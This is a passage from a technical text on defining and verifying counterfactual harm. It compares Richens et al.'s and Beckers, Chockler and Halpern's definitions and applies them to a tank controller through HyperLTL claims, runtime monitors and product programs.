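An action is needlessly harmful (the paper's term is "strictly harmful") if some other action gives at least as much expected utility with less expected harm. The theorem requires two actions besides the default such that, for any two of the three, the best outcome of either is better for the person than the worst outcome of the other. This excludes, for example, a patient who would always rather die treated than recover untreated. Under these conditions, for every factual objective there is some change in how outcomes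 arise after which a policy that maximises the objective is needlessly harmful. Retraining the program after the change doesn't prevent this.

The treatments illustrate the proof. Suppose a program must choose between treatment 2 and a hypothetical treatment 3, which also cures 80% of patients and has an expected harm of 0.1. If only robust patients have the allergy, treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.2 and is the needlessly harmful choice. If no robust patient has it, treatment 2 has no expected harm and treatment 3 is the needlessly harmful choice. The recovery rates are the same in both cases, so a factual objective must rank the treatments the same way in both, which is wrong in one of them. Scoring them equally doesn't help, because the program could then still choose the needlessly harmful one.

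Penalised utility with λ above zero never has this problem. Switching to an action with no less utility and less harm always raises V.

The theorem shows that a bad environment exists, but not that anyone is likely to encounter it. It is also weaker for a program that maximises the person's own utility. Such a program can be needlessly harmful only when a less harmful action ties exactly with the chosen one on expected utility, since otherwise the less harmful action would be worse on average. A tester who scores each controller on its own outcomes can still check the total-harm claim, but the theorem implies that no choice of score will also enforce a bound on induced harm in every environment.

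Penalising risk doesn't solve the problem either. In one of the paper's examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, give or take $100. Her software assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return the $80. A program that penalises variance never makes the $10 trade, however heavy the penalty. If the penalty is heavy enough, it cancels the investment, because the penalty also covers ordinary market swings that the program didn't cause. A program that penalises harm instead makes the $10 trade if its harm aversion is 12 or more.

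### A drug dose

The paper's practical example is aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. It uses a published model, fitted to randomised trials, that predicts how much a patient's symptoms improve at each daily dose, with no drug as the default. The average improvement peaks at 19.3 mg a day. But patients respond differently, and these differences grow with the dose, so at higher doses more patients do worse than they would have without the drug.

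A dose somewhat below the one that maximises average improvement reduces expected harm by 90% and reduces the improvement by only 2%. Halving the harm reduces the improvement by 0.2%. This is because the improvement curve is nearly flat around its peak, while harm is still rising steeply there.

These percentages apply to a very small quantity. With the paper's parameters, its formula gives an expected harm of about 0.005 points on the symptom scale at 19.3 mg, against an average improvement of about 10.4 points. That is why even a harm aversion of 100 lowers the best dose only to 17.3 mg. The calculation also assumes that the part of a patient's progress unrelated to the dose would have been the same without the drug, so it cancels out of the comparison. The trials could not check this, since no patient was both on and off the drug at the same time.

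Subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average improvement also leads to lower doses in this model, but it can increase harm in others. Richens and his co-authors show this by changing the model so that outcomes vary widely among untreated patients and the drug reduces that variation. The variance penalty then selects a dose that gives less improvement and more harm than the dose with the best average, so the failure doesn't depend on a tie.

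### A rival definition

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, first ask whether the action caused a bad outcome. The simplest test of causation, the but-for test, checks whether the outcome would have been different without the action. This test fails when a second cause would have produced the same outcome, so they use a more elaborate test developed by Halpern.

Let X be the action, with actual value x, and let O be the outcome, with actual value o. They say that X = x rather than X = x′ causes O = o rather than O = o′ under three conditions:

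- AC1: X = x and O = o both actually happened.
- AC2: There is a set W of variables such that, if we hold W at its actual values and change X to x′, the outcome is o′, which differs from o.
- AC3: X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it would meet the first two conditions.

If W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test. AC3 matters only when X combines several events.

The definition of harm adds a utility u for each outcome and a default utility d. The action X = x harms a person if there are an alternative x′ and an outcome o′ that satisfy the following:

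- H1: u(o) < d.
- H2: X = x rather than X = x′ causes O = o rather than O = o′, and u(o) < u(o′).

The action strictly harms the person if it also satisfies a third condition:

- H3: u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is the outcome of changing X to x′ without holding anything else fixed.

The default here is a level of wellbeing, which may be one that no available action achieves. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing it and expect reasonable people to disagree about the choice.

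Their quantitative paper measures the harm relative to one alternative as

max{0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)}

and takes the largest value over all the alternatives and outcomes that pass the causal test. If none passes, the harm is zero. For example, suppose that a restaurant bill is $100, the customary tip is 20%, and utility is the tip divided by 100. If a customer has only $5 and leaves $1, the harm to the waiter is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. If she has $30, any tip of $20 or more does no harm.

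Under this definition, Beckers and colleagues take recovery as the default utility and compare each treatment with every alternative, including the other treatment. Treatment 2 causes every death that follows it, because it kills the patient before the disease can, so its harm is 0.2. Of the 20% who die on treatment 1, four in five would have survived on treatment 2, so its harm is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Treatment 1 does harm only because treatment 2 is available, so its harm would fall to zero if the hospital stopped stocking treatment 2.

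The same thing happens with the tank. If "no harm" is the default utility and all four policies are available, the new controller's harm is 0.08, the same as its total harm, because some other policy would have kept the site safe in both the surge and the voltage dip. This compares the controller with an operator who knew the scenario in advance. To recover the induced harm of 0.03, the analyst has to limit the alternatives to the chosen reference.

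When the scenario is uncertain, Beckers and colleagues multiply the harm in each scenario by a weight that depends on its probability, then add up the results. The weights reflect people's tendency to ignore some small risks and exaggerate others. A verifier should be careful with these weights, because they can leave out deaths that a safety claim is meant to count. In an example about driving speed, a one-in-two-million chance of death gets zero weight, to match how people behave.

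### Failing to benefit, preemption and preventing worse

In the standard example of failing to benefit, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the counterfactual comparative account, applied literally, counts Batman's decision as a harm. Both definitions avoid this result through their choice of default. Richens and his co-authors make "not giving" the default action, so Batman's decision is compared with itself and does no harm. Beckers and colleagues set the default utility at the level of having no clubs, so H1 fails.

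Both verdicts depend on what Robin is entitled to expect. Keeping the clubs would harm him if he had already paid for them, or if he were a caddy who received a new set every season. Likewise, the expected harm of the controller that never moves the valve depends on the reference. It is zero relative to the untouched valve, but 0.25, the probability of a slow rise, relative to the old controller.

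Preemption occurs when one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost the clubs either way, so the basic formula gives zero harm, although Alice robbed him. The paper therefore adds *path-specific harm*, which counts only the effects along chosen routes through the causal model. Here, the analyst excludes the route from Alice's theft to Eve's behaviour. In the imagined world without Alice's theft, Eve still does what she actually did, which was nothing, so Bob keeps his clubs and the harm is 1. The rival definition gives the same answer by putting Eve's behaviour into the set W.

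The every-run claim also leaves out harm that a controller causes if the same harm would have happened anyway. Suppose that on a surge day the controller shuts the valve by mistake and floods the site ten minutes before the surge would have. This flood isn't counted, which is reasonable when choosing which controller to install, since the site floods either way. An engineer looking for faults should calculate the path-specific harm, because the controller may make the same mistake on a day when there is no surge and cause a flood that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

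The hardest cases are actions that prevent something worse. Richens and his co-authors describe two with identical causal models. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing $2. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to stop Eve, shoots Bob so that he dies without pain. Most people would agree that Alice harmed Bob in the first case, but many would deny it in the second. Since the models are identical, no formula that uses only the model and the utilities can give both answers. They use the path-specific harm for the theft and the total harm for the shooting, and treat "did Alice harm Bob?" as two different questions.

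Beckers and colleagues use the example of an automated car that finds a stationary car ahead. Its driver, Bob, needs ten seconds to take over, but the crash is eight seconds away. The car swerves into a safety fence and Bob suffers a minor injury. His utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 after hitting the fence and 0 after hitting the stationary car. If we remove the swerve but hold fixed that the car didn't hit the stationary one, Bob is unhurt. With a default utility of 1, H1 and H2 therefore hold and the swerve harmed him. H3 fails, because without the swerve he would have suffered a worse injury. The manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified, but Bob can reply that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered clear. If the model includes that option and he is right about his driving, the swerve was a strict harm.

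The quantitative paper leaves out H3 in the expectation that it will rarely matter, but it matters a great deal in this example. The paper's formula gives the swerve a harm of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Doing nothing also scores 0.5, since swerving would have raised Bob's utility from 0 to 0.5. If the fence injury were slightly worse, with a utility of 0.4, the swerve would score 0.6 and doing nothing 0.4. A car that minimised this measure would then drive into the stationary vehicle. The paper mentions a stricter version that sets the harm to zero whenever H3 fails, and a designer who wants to minimise harm should use that one.

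### What each side says against the other

Beckers and colleagues object that the formula can never count a default action as harmful. Suppose a doctor follows the clinical guidelines in giving a drug, and the patient has a severe allergic reaction to it. If following the guidelines is the default, the formula finds no harm. Richens and his co-authors reply that this result is trivial because it compares the action with itself. They say the doctor should compare giving the drug with not giving it to learn whether it harmed the patient. The reply is correct, but it makes whoever chooses the default responsible for choosing a suitable one, as with the site manual that told operators to flood a neighbour's field.

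A second objection is that, if "no treatment" is the default, treating nobody harms nobody, so minimising harm alone favours leaving patients untreated over giving them treatment 2, even though treatment 2 saves many more lives. Under penalised utility, treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so no treatment is preferred only if λ exceeds 3. The objection also applies to a bound on induced harm, because a controller that copies the reference always passes. A site that wants an improvement should therefore also require some prevented harm.

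The third objection, from Beckers and colleagues, is that the freedom to choose paths lets modellers tailor the result. They ask for a principled way to choose. The reply is that medical researchers already choose paths when they measure the effects of treatments. For example, if a trial gives extra care to patients in its control group, a researcher who wants to know what the drug does by itself has to exclude the effect of that care. This shows that choosing paths is a respectable practice, but it doesn't provide a principle for choosing them. A verifier can limit the problem by fixing the paths before seeing any results.

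In the other direction, Richens and his co-authors argue that the rival definition finds harm where there is none. A soldier is drowning while an officer stands on the bank. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays put and the second sniper kills the soldier. If we hold fixed that the first sniper didn't fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so the definition counts the officer's decision as a harm. But the soldier would have died whatever the officer did.

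In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, the expanded journal version, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2024) respond with a simpler example of the same kind and concede that actual causation isn't fully solved. Some pairs of cases have the same causal structure, yet people judge them differently, and a common remedy is to add norms about what people ought to do. They set the problem aside because it affects every use of causation, not only harm, so the counterexample remains unanswered.

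Another criticism is that the default utility lets later good fortune erase a harm. If Alice steals money from Bob and a sympathetic colleague gives him the same amount, Bob ends up with what he had at the start. If that is the default, H1 fails and the theft counts as harmless. Likewise, a controller could flood a neighbour's field and count as harmless because an insurer paid. The path-specific formula handles the theft case by excluding the colleague's response.

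Finally, the rival definition is hard to compute. Beckers and colleagues prove that deciding whether an action did harm is DP-complete, so every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. They expect this to matter little, because most models of harm have few variables and large ones often have symmetries to exploit, and they note that the but-for version takes much less computation. Richens and his co-authors reply that even their dose model, with its continuous range of doses, doesn't fit the few-variables description.

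For controllers, the critics have the stronger argument. A controller that acts every second takes 100 steps in under two minutes. With one intermediate variable per step, the model then has 100 such variables and about 10³⁰ possible choices for the set W. The but-for comparison needs only two runs for each exogenous input, so it is the practical choice for comparing whole policies. The search for actual causes is better suited to investigating a single accident with a small model.

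### What a verifier has to write down

The number that comes out of either definition depends on choices that the definition doesn't make. A verifier has to record four of them.

The first is the causal model, with its variables, equations, probabilities and range of available actions. For the tank, the model is the table of scenarios, and the only action is the choice between the policies. The range of actions belongs in the record because, in the car example, Bob and the manufacturer disagree only about whether the car could have alerted him.

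The record should next state the harm measure, because changing it can change the result. If an overheated machine counts as ten times as harmful as a flood, instead of equally harmful as in the tank table, the new controller passes the total-harm claim against full shutdown that it previously failed, at 0.08 against 0.70. The record should also state whose harm the measure covers. If a controller floods one neighbour's field and saves another's, adding up their utilities before applying the formula can give zero harm, even though one of them lost a crop. Applying the formula to each neighbour separately reveals that loss. Beckers and colleagues suggest listing in advance the groups that a policy must not burden disproportionately, and adding a penalty if the average harm within one of them exceeds the overall average by more than a set margin.

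The verifier also has to state the default. In Richens et al.'s formula, the default is an action or a possibly randomized policy, while in the rival definition it is a utility. A default policy suits a comparison between controllers because a verifier can run it. A default utility of "no harm" brings back the fixed limit that no policy at the site can meet.

The last item is the set of causal paths that count. For example, operators may watch a tank less closely once it has a controller. Someone deciding whether to install the controller should count that path, but someone comparing two versions of its software might leave it out. The French rule against taking credit for passengers who give up their cars similarly excludes a path.

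## Giving both systems the same environment and writing the claim down

All three claims compare the controller and the reference on the same exogenous input, which neither policy influences. But much of a real controller's environment reacts to what it does. An operator opens a drain when the water looks high, and other drivers brake when a car cuts in. These people would have acted differently if the reference had been running, so whoever makes the claim has to decide what "the same environment" means when it includes them.

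### Three readings of "the same environment"

Under one reading, giving both systems the same environment means recording everything that reached the controller from outside, including what people did, and replaying it to the reference. *Partial Contracts Suffice* (Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues, 2026) compares an old and a new version of a program in this way. If both versions call an outside function with unpredictable outputs, those outputs count as part of the input, so both versions get the same ones. This is reasonable as long as the outputs don't depend on what the version did beforehand.

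*Online Control via Counterfactual Tracking* (2026) applies the same reading to a physical process. It freezes the disturbances from a finished run and reruns each rival policy on them, from the same starting state, in the model

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + wₜ.

Here xₜ is the state at time t, uₜ is the policy's action, wₜ is the disturbance, and A and B are fixed matrices that describe the process. Each rival policy gets its own run with the same disturbances, even if some of them came from a person who would have responded differently to that policy's actions.

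The second reading gives both systems the same environment strategy, which is a rule that determines what the environment does next from what it has observed so far. An operator's strategy might be "open the drain when the gauge passes the red mark". The operator can then act differently in the two runs if the gauge reads differently. This reading assumes that the analyst knows the rule and that the rule is the same whichever system is installed. An operator who stops watching the gauge because there is now a controller breaks the second assumption, unless the rule covers that case.

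The third reading allows any environment behaviour, chosen separately for each system. It needs no model of the people involved, and a claim that passes holds whatever they do. It also covers an attacker who studies each system before deciding how to attack it. However, it compares the controller in its worst environment with the reference in its best. If the weather may differ too, the tank's old controller counts as more harmful than an identical copy of itself, because it floods the site in a surge but not on a calm day. The reading is therefore useful only when the two systems share at least the scenario.

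### An operator who catches slow rises

Suppose the tank has a manual drain, and an operator who opens it when the gauge passes the red mark. There is time to do this only in a slow rise. When the valve is left alone, the operator catches a fraction q of slow rises and misses the rest. The probability of harm under inaction is then

0.25(1 − q) + 0.05,

where 0.05 is the surge, which nobody can stop. The new controller's total is still 0.08. The two are equal at q = 0.88, and for a more attentive operator the untouched valve is the safer choice. At q = 0.9, for example, it causes harm with probability 0.075. The controller then prevents 0.025 and induces 0.03, so the total-harm claim fails.

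A replay of recorded inputs would miss this. The new controller opens the valve in time in every slow rise, so the gauge never reaches the red mark and the operator never touches the drain. The recording therefore contains no rescue, and replaying it with the valve left untouched produces a flood in every slow rise, whatever q is.

| Reading | Harm under the untouched valve | Total-harm claim for the new controller |
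|---|---|---|
| Same recorded inputs | 0.30 | passes |
| Same operator strategy | 0.30 − 0.25q | passes if q is at most 0.88 |
| Any operator behaviour for each system | between 0.05 and 0.30 | fails, since the operator might catch every slow rise |

All three readings give the same result when the old controller is the reference, because neither controller lets the gauge reach the mark in a slow rise. The choice of reading matters when people would have seen different things under the two systems. Estimating q requires evidence from days when the valve was left alone, such as records from before the site had any controller.

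### When a replay flatters the controller

Researchers who study learning in repeated games have had the same difficulty. In the standard setting, a program chooses an action in each round and an opponent determines how much it loses. The program's regret is its total loss minus the loss of the best alternative sequence of actions. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) points out that the usual definition evaluates the alternative against the opponent's reactions to what the program actually did. This could never happen, because the opponent would have to react to one sequence of actions while the program secretly played another.

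A program can exploit this. Suppose that whenever the program takes a certain action, the opponent inflicts the maximum loss in the next round, whatever the program does in that round. A program that keeps repeating the action loses heavily, but every alternative appears to lose just as much, so its regret stops growing. A controller could pass a replay in the same way. If its erratic behaviour led the operators to lock the drain shut, the recording would include the locked drain, so the reference would flood too.

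Arora and colleagues propose policy regret, which compares the program's loss with the loss it would have had if it had followed the alternative from the start. They prove that no program can keep policy regret low against every opponent, because an opponent may impose higher losses forever in response to the first action. But if the opponent responds only to the last m actions, repeating one action for more than m rounds shows, after the first m, the loss that always taking that action would have produced. A site could use this idea by alternating two controllers in long blocks and ignoring the start of each, provided that the previous block soon stops affecting the water level and the operators. Because the blocks would have different weather, this would help compare total harm but not check the every-run claim.

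Recordings are enough for one related problem, checking whether a deterministic program can leak one user's secrets to another. Clark and Hunt (2008) prove in *Non-Interference for Deterministic Interactive Programs* that checking every fixed sequence of inputs to such a program also covers users who react to what they see. This is because a user who knows the program can work out its outputs in advance and write down the planned reactions as a fixed sequence.

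The result doesn't carry over to harm claims, because they compare two programs rather than describe one. Suppose the site had an emergency button that prevented the surge flood under either system. For any fixed sequence of button presses, either both systems flood in a surge or neither does, so no recording shows the controller doing more harm. But an operator who presses the button only if the valve hasn't moved would prevent the flood with the untouched valve and allow it under the controller. Checking recordings would therefore miss the induced harm, even though both systems are deterministic.

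### The every-run claim as a formula

Engineers often write requirements on a single run in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds words such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, extend it to HyperLTL, which can name several runs and compare them. Put the runs of the new controller and the reference into one collection, each with a label showing which system produced it. The every-run claim is then

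∀π. ∀π′. [new(π) ∧ ref(π′) ∧ G(in(π) ↔ in(π′))] → [F harm(π) → F harm(π′)]

The symbols mean the following:

- ∀π. ∀π′. means "for every run π and every run π′ in the collection".
- new(π) and ref(π′) are the labels. They hold if π comes from the new controller and π′ from the reference.
- in(π) is the exogenous input on run π at the current moment, and ↔ means that the two sides agree. An input with several signals needs one such comparison for each.
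- harm(π) means that harm is happening on run π at the current moment.
- G means "at every moment" and F means "at some moment".
- ∧ means "and", while → means "if … then".

The formula requires that if harm ever occurs on a run of the new controller, it also occurs at some point on every run of the reference with the same exogenous input throughout. For the tank with the valve left alone, the voltage dip makes the formula false.

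The formula also fixes the reading of "the same environment". If the operator's use of the drain is part of *in*, both systems get the same recorded actions. If it isn't, and the model allows the operator to do anything, the operator's behaviour can differ freely between the runs. To require a common strategy, we can leave the operator's actions out of *in* and add the condition

(act(π) ↔ act(π′)) W ¬(seen(π) ↔ seen(π′)),

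where *act* is what the operator does and *seen* is what the operator observes. W is the "weak until": the left side must hold up to the moment when the right side becomes true, or for ever if it never does. The operator must therefore do the same thing in both runs until something looks different. Beutner and Finkbeiner (2025), in *Strategy Logic, Imperfect Information, and Hyperproperties*, use a condition of this form to describe someone who can see only part of a system.

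This condition constrains very little once the runs diverge. An operator who sees the valve in different positions can follow a single rule and still attempt a rescue in one run and do nothing in the other. A claim about every possible operator strategy is therefore nearly as strict as one that lets the operator treat the two systems differently. To benefit from the second reading, the analyst has to model a particular operator, as with q here, or at least limit what operators might do.

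HyperLTL compares runs at the same moment on a common clock, so if the controller and the reference take steps of different lengths, the model needs pauses to keep them aligned. HyperLTL also has no symbol for probability, which Clarkson and colleagues leave to later work. It can't express the total-harm claim or the bound on induced harm.

### A reference that could behave in several ways

The formula assumes nothing about how many runs the reference has on a given input. If the reference is nondeterministic, meaning that its model allows several outcomes for one input, the formula demands that all of them contain harm before it excuses the controller. A more lenient claim excuses the controller if the reference might have caused harm:

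∀π. ∃π′. new(π) → [ref(π′) ∧ G(in(π) ↔ in(π′)) ∧ (F harm(π) → F harm(π′))]

where ∃π′ means "there is a run π′".

Suppose nobody is sure how the untouched valve behaves in a voltage dip, so the model allows it either to stay where it is or to drift shut and flood the site. The new controller still fails the strict claim, because the site stays dry in one of the reference's two possible runs in the dip. It passes the lenient claim, because the site floods in the other run, and in the surge the reference floods the site anyway.

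A vaguer model of the reference can make the lenient claim easier to pass, because each extra behaviour the modeller allows as a precaution can excuse more harm by the controller. It makes the strict claim harder to pass, so a pass remains valid if the real reference does only some of what the model allows. A safety case should normally use the strict version, or remove the uncertainty by treating its source as part of the exogenous input. *Online Control via Counterfactual Tracking* does this for randomised policies by fixing each policy's random numbers before the run and reusing them when it reruns the policy.

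Lenient comparisons have established uses. Charalambous and colleagues want a new version of a program to agree with the old one only where the old one worked, since a bug fix has to change something. Their definition covers an input only if every run of the old version on it is correct, so if even one run is wrong, the new version may do anything on that input. Clarkson and colleagues express a form of noninterference in the same pattern, requiring each run to look, to a low-clearance observer, like some run with dummy values in place of the secret inputs.

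A formula that mixes "for every" with "there is" is also harder to check. *On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information* (2025) treats the check as a game between two players. For the tank, one player would choose the controller's run and the other would try to answer with a suitable run of the reference. A winning strategy for the second player is a certificate that others can check easily.

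### No more harm at any moment

The formula above asks only whether harm occurs at some time. It accepts a controller that floods the site in the morning if the reference would have flooded it in the evening. To rule this out, replace the last bracket with

¬harm(π) W harm(π′),

where ¬ means "not". Now the controller may not cause harm until the reference has done so, or does so at the same moment. Beutner and Finkbeiner (2024), in *Hyper Strategy Logic*, use the same pattern to state that no player could reach its own goal strictly sooner by switching to a different strategy. The controller described earlier, whose mistake floods the site ten minutes ahead of the surge, passes the original claim and fails this one.

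A third version compares the two systems continuously:

G(harm(π) → harm(π′)).

The continuous version requires the reference's tank to be overflowing whenever the controller's tank is. This is equivalent to the weak-until version if *harm* means "the site has flooded at some point today", but stricter if it means "water is spilling now". Suppose the reference would have spilled water from 2:50 to 3:00 and the controller spills water from 3:00 to 3:10. The weak-until version passes because the reference's spill came first, but the continuous version fails.

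The choice also affects how soon we can detect a violation. Under the original claim, a flood at noon isn't enough to show a violation, because the reference might still flood later. We have to wait until a deadline, such as the end of the day. Under either of the other versions, the first unexcused flood is enough.

### Turning the comparison into a monitor

In some cases the every-run claim is a trace property after all, so each run of the controller can be judged on its own. This happens when the reference is deterministic and its run depends only on exogenous inputs that the controller's log contains. Let w be the exogenous input in the controller's run π. Given the same starting state, the reference has exactly one run on that input, which we can call R(w). In the formula, π′ can then only be R(w), so the claim reduces to

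for every run π of the controller: if harm occurs on π, it occurs on R(w).

Since w is part of π, everything in this statement depends on π alone. An engineer can therefore build the reference into a monitor, a program that watches the controller at work and raises an alarm when it breaks a requirement. For the tank, the monitor would

1. start a simulated copy of the tank at the same level as the real one,
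2. at each step, feed the copy the recorded exogenous input and move its valve as the reference would,
3. note whether the copy has overflowed, and
4. raise an alarm if the real tank overflows when the copy has not.

The fourth step checks the weak-until version. For the original claim, the monitor would raise the alarm only at the end of the day.

An analyst can calculate the inflow from the log even if it wasn't recorded. If the tank holds 500 litres, the valve releases 40 and the next reading is 520, then 60 litres must have flowed in. A copy that also started at 500 and released 30 would now hold 530. The same subtraction recovers wₜ in the matrix model, as long as the analyst knows A and B and can measure the whole state. It stops working when the tank is full, because the level no longer rises and nobody knows how much water spilled. The site therefore needs an inflow meter for the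 days when the tank overflows, which are the days that matter most.

Without such a shortcut, monitoring a relational property takes a lot of memory and computation. Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *Monitoring Hyperproperties*, note that standard methods for monitoring single runs don't apply. According to *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2021), the monitor must store the runs it has seen and keep checking the set as it grows, whereas an ordinary monitor can usually discard a run after checking it. The tank's monitor needs to store only the current state of its copy. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025) studies the more general case in which some of the compared runs are constructed instead of observed.

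This approach can still be used with a nondeterministic reference, but the monitor then has to track the set of states the reference could have reached. If the reference's model has n states, there are up to 2ⁿ such sets.

The reduction fails if the environment's reaction isn't in the log. When the level rises slowly under the new controller, the operator does nothing, and no sensor records what they would have done if the valve had been left untouched. The copy floods, and the monitor wrongly counts this as a flood the controller prevented, although the operator might have caught it. Adding the operator's rule to the copy solves this only if the rule is right and the log shows whatever it depends on, such as whether anyone was in the control room.

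It also fails for the total-harm claim, because that claim is about a probability, which a single run can't establish. The monitor can still label each run as induced harm, prevented harm or neither, but checking the claim requires many such labels or a calculation from the model.

### Logics for environments that react

HyperLTL formulas can refer to runs but not to the strategies that produce them. Beutner and Finkbeiner (2021), in *A Temporal Logic for Strategic Hyperproperties*, introduce HyperATL∗, in which groups of agents choose the runs through their strategies. HyperATL∗ can also handle runs that proceed at different speeds. The later paper *HyperATL* (2022) reports that model checking is decidable for the full logic, meaning that an algorithm can always determine whether a finite model satisfies a formula. Beutner and Finkbeiner (2023), in *On Alternating-Time Temporal Logic, Hyperproperties,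 and Strategy Sharing*, add a way to require that agents share a strategy. Comparing two systems with the same operator needs this requirement, and model checking remains decidable with it.

Their *Hyper Strategy Logic* gives each strategy a name. If we treat the two policies as given, the every-run claim for any operator who uses the same rule with both is

∀z. ∀v. [F harm(π) → F harm(π′)] with π: (new, z, v) and π′: (ref, z, v),

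where z is the operator's strategy and v determines the weather. Each list in brackets shows who produces the run. Replacing ∀z with ∃z asks something different and useful: is there any operating procedure under which the new controller never causes harm that the reference would have avoided? The extra freedom has a cost, because model checking for the full logic is undecidable, although Beutner and Finkbeiner identify a large decidable fragment.

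Strategies in this logic can depend on the entire state, including details that no operator can see, such as the software's internal variables. The 2025 paper shows that the logic can still express limits on what an operator sees, and that it is as expressive as an existing logic built for that purpose, except for formulas that nest one claim about strategies inside another. For the tank, the analyst should state whether the operator can tell which controller is running, because if the operator can, even a single shared rule can prescribe less watching when the new controller is running.

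*A Hyperlogic for Strategies in Stochastic Games (Extended Version)* (Gerlach, Löding and Ábrahám, 2025) adds probabilities. One of its formulas expresses that a player has a strategy at least as likely to reach its goal as any alternative, while the opponent follows the same strategy in both plays. The same construction expresses the total-harm claim if the operator is the opponent, the event is a flood, and "at least" is changed to "at most". Model checking is again undecidable in general, but it becomes decidable if strategies have bounded memory, a mild restriction for an operator following a written procedure.

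## Checking every run with a product of the two systems

The every-run claim is about pairs of runs, but most verification tools analyse one program at a time. Engineers therefore combine the two systems into a single program, called a product, in which every run contains one run of each. An ordinary verifier can then try either to prove that the product never reaches a forbidden state or to find an input that takes it there. *Thirty-seven years of relational Hoare logic* (Naumann, 2020) traces the idea to a little-known paper that Nissim Francez published in 1983. Researchers in computer security later rediscovered it as self-composition, a product of a program with a renamed copy of itself.

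### Building the product

To build the product, an engineer

1. copies both systems into one program, each with its own model of the tank,
2. renames the variables so that neither system can overwrite the other's,
3. feeds both the same exogenous input, and
4. adds a flag that goes up if the controller has caused harm and the reference has not.

The code below does this for a simplified version of the new controller and the untouched valve. Both tanks start with 50 litres and overflow above 100. Names ending in 1 belong to the controller's tank and those ending in 2 to the reference's.

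```
level1 := 50;  harm1 := false;  restart := 0
level2 := 50;  harm2 := false

every minute:
    read inflow w and supply voltage u

    if u < 20 then restart := 10
    if restart > 0 then { valve1 := 0;  restart := restart - 1 }
    else if level1 > 60 then valve1 := 40
    else valve1 := 10
    level1 := level1 + w - valve1
    if level1 > 100 then harm1 := true

    level2 := level2 + w - 10
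    if level2 > 100 then harm2 := true

    flag := harm1 and not harm2
```

The verifier must check every possible sequence of inflows and voltages. Because the code updates the flag every minute, it tests the stricter version of the claim, in which the controller must not flood the site before the reference does. The code covers only floods. Overheating would need its own flag and a different proof, since a lower water level in the tank leaves less water for cooling.

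### Running the systems in turn or in step

The code runs the two systems in step, one minute at a time. An engineer could instead run the controller's whole day first and then replay the recorded inputs to the reference. Both products contain the same pairs of complete runs, but the one that runs in step is much easier to verify.

To prove that the flag never goes up, a verifier needs an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that each pass through the loop preserves. Leave out the two lines about restarting for now. For the systems in step, this invariant is enough:

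level1 ≤ level2, and if harm1 then harm2.

Both tanks start at the same level. Every minute the same inflow enters both, and the controller releases at least 10 litres while the untouched valve releases exactly 10. The controller's tank therefore never holds more water than the other, and it can't pass 100 litres unless the other does too. The proof holds for any amount of inflow.

If the systems run in turn, the verifier reaches the end of the controller's day before the reference has started. It then has to carry forward everything about that day that determines whether the reference will flood. For a day on which the controller flooded, it needs a statement such as "there is a minute k for which

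50 + (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ) − 10k > 100".

This formula contains a sum that can have any number of terms, and the verifier needs another invariant to show that the reference's level follows it too. Tools that search for invariants automatically are much more likely to find "level1 ≤ level2".

Naumann gives a similar example with a program that computes the factorial x! in a loop. To prove that a larger input never gives a smaller result, we could first prove that the program computes factorials and then that factorials grow. If we instead run two copies in step, we only need to show that the copy with the larger input always has the larger counter and partial result.

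The invariant is less obvious when the reference also reacts. Suppose the reference opens its valve to 40 as well, but only above 70 litres. The controller's tank still never becomes the fuller one, but "level1 ≤ level2" no longer works as an invariant by itself. From levels of 55 and 75, an inflow of 10 would lead to 55 and 45, because only the reference would open its valve. Levels of 55 and 75 never occur together, since level2 is always either equal to level1 or exactly 30 litres above it. Adding this fact to the invariant completes the proof. Francez asked for a formal account of when products make proofs simpler, and according to Naumann the question is still open.

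### The verifier finds the voltage dip

With the restart lines back in place, the proof fails. One counterexample is an ordinary day with an inflow of 10 litres a minute, on which the voltage drops in the first minute:

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New controller's tank | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 | 110 |
| Valve left alone | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

This is the voltage dip from the original table of scenarios. The verifier might return a different counterexample, such as a dip with an inflow of 60 litres in the first minute, but every counterexample must include a dip because the proof holds for every run without one.

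A simple repair is to add the line "assume u ≥ 20" after the inputs, which makes the verifier ignore every input with a lower voltage. The controller then never restarts, and the invariant holds again. The claim is now that the new controller causes no flood that the untouched valve would have avoided, provided the supply voltage stays at 20 volts or more.

This assumption makes the proof work, but it doesn't make the site safer. The voltage dip accounts for all of the new controller's induced harm, so the assumption excludes exactly the days on which the controller does worse. It is useful only if someone makes it true, for example by installing a backup battery. If the battery works in nine dips out of ten, induced harm falls from 0.03 to 0.003, but the site then depends on a battery that somebody has to test and replace.

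It would be better to change the controller so that it restarts with the valve at 10 instead of closed. It would then always release at least as much as the untouched valve, and the claim would hold at any voltage.

An assumption can also be impossible to satisfy. If the modeled power supply never exceeds 12 volts, "assume u ≥ 20" rules out every input, so any claim passes. Charalambous and colleagues' tool checks for this and reports such a proof as inconclusive.

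### Does the new version fail where the old one worked?

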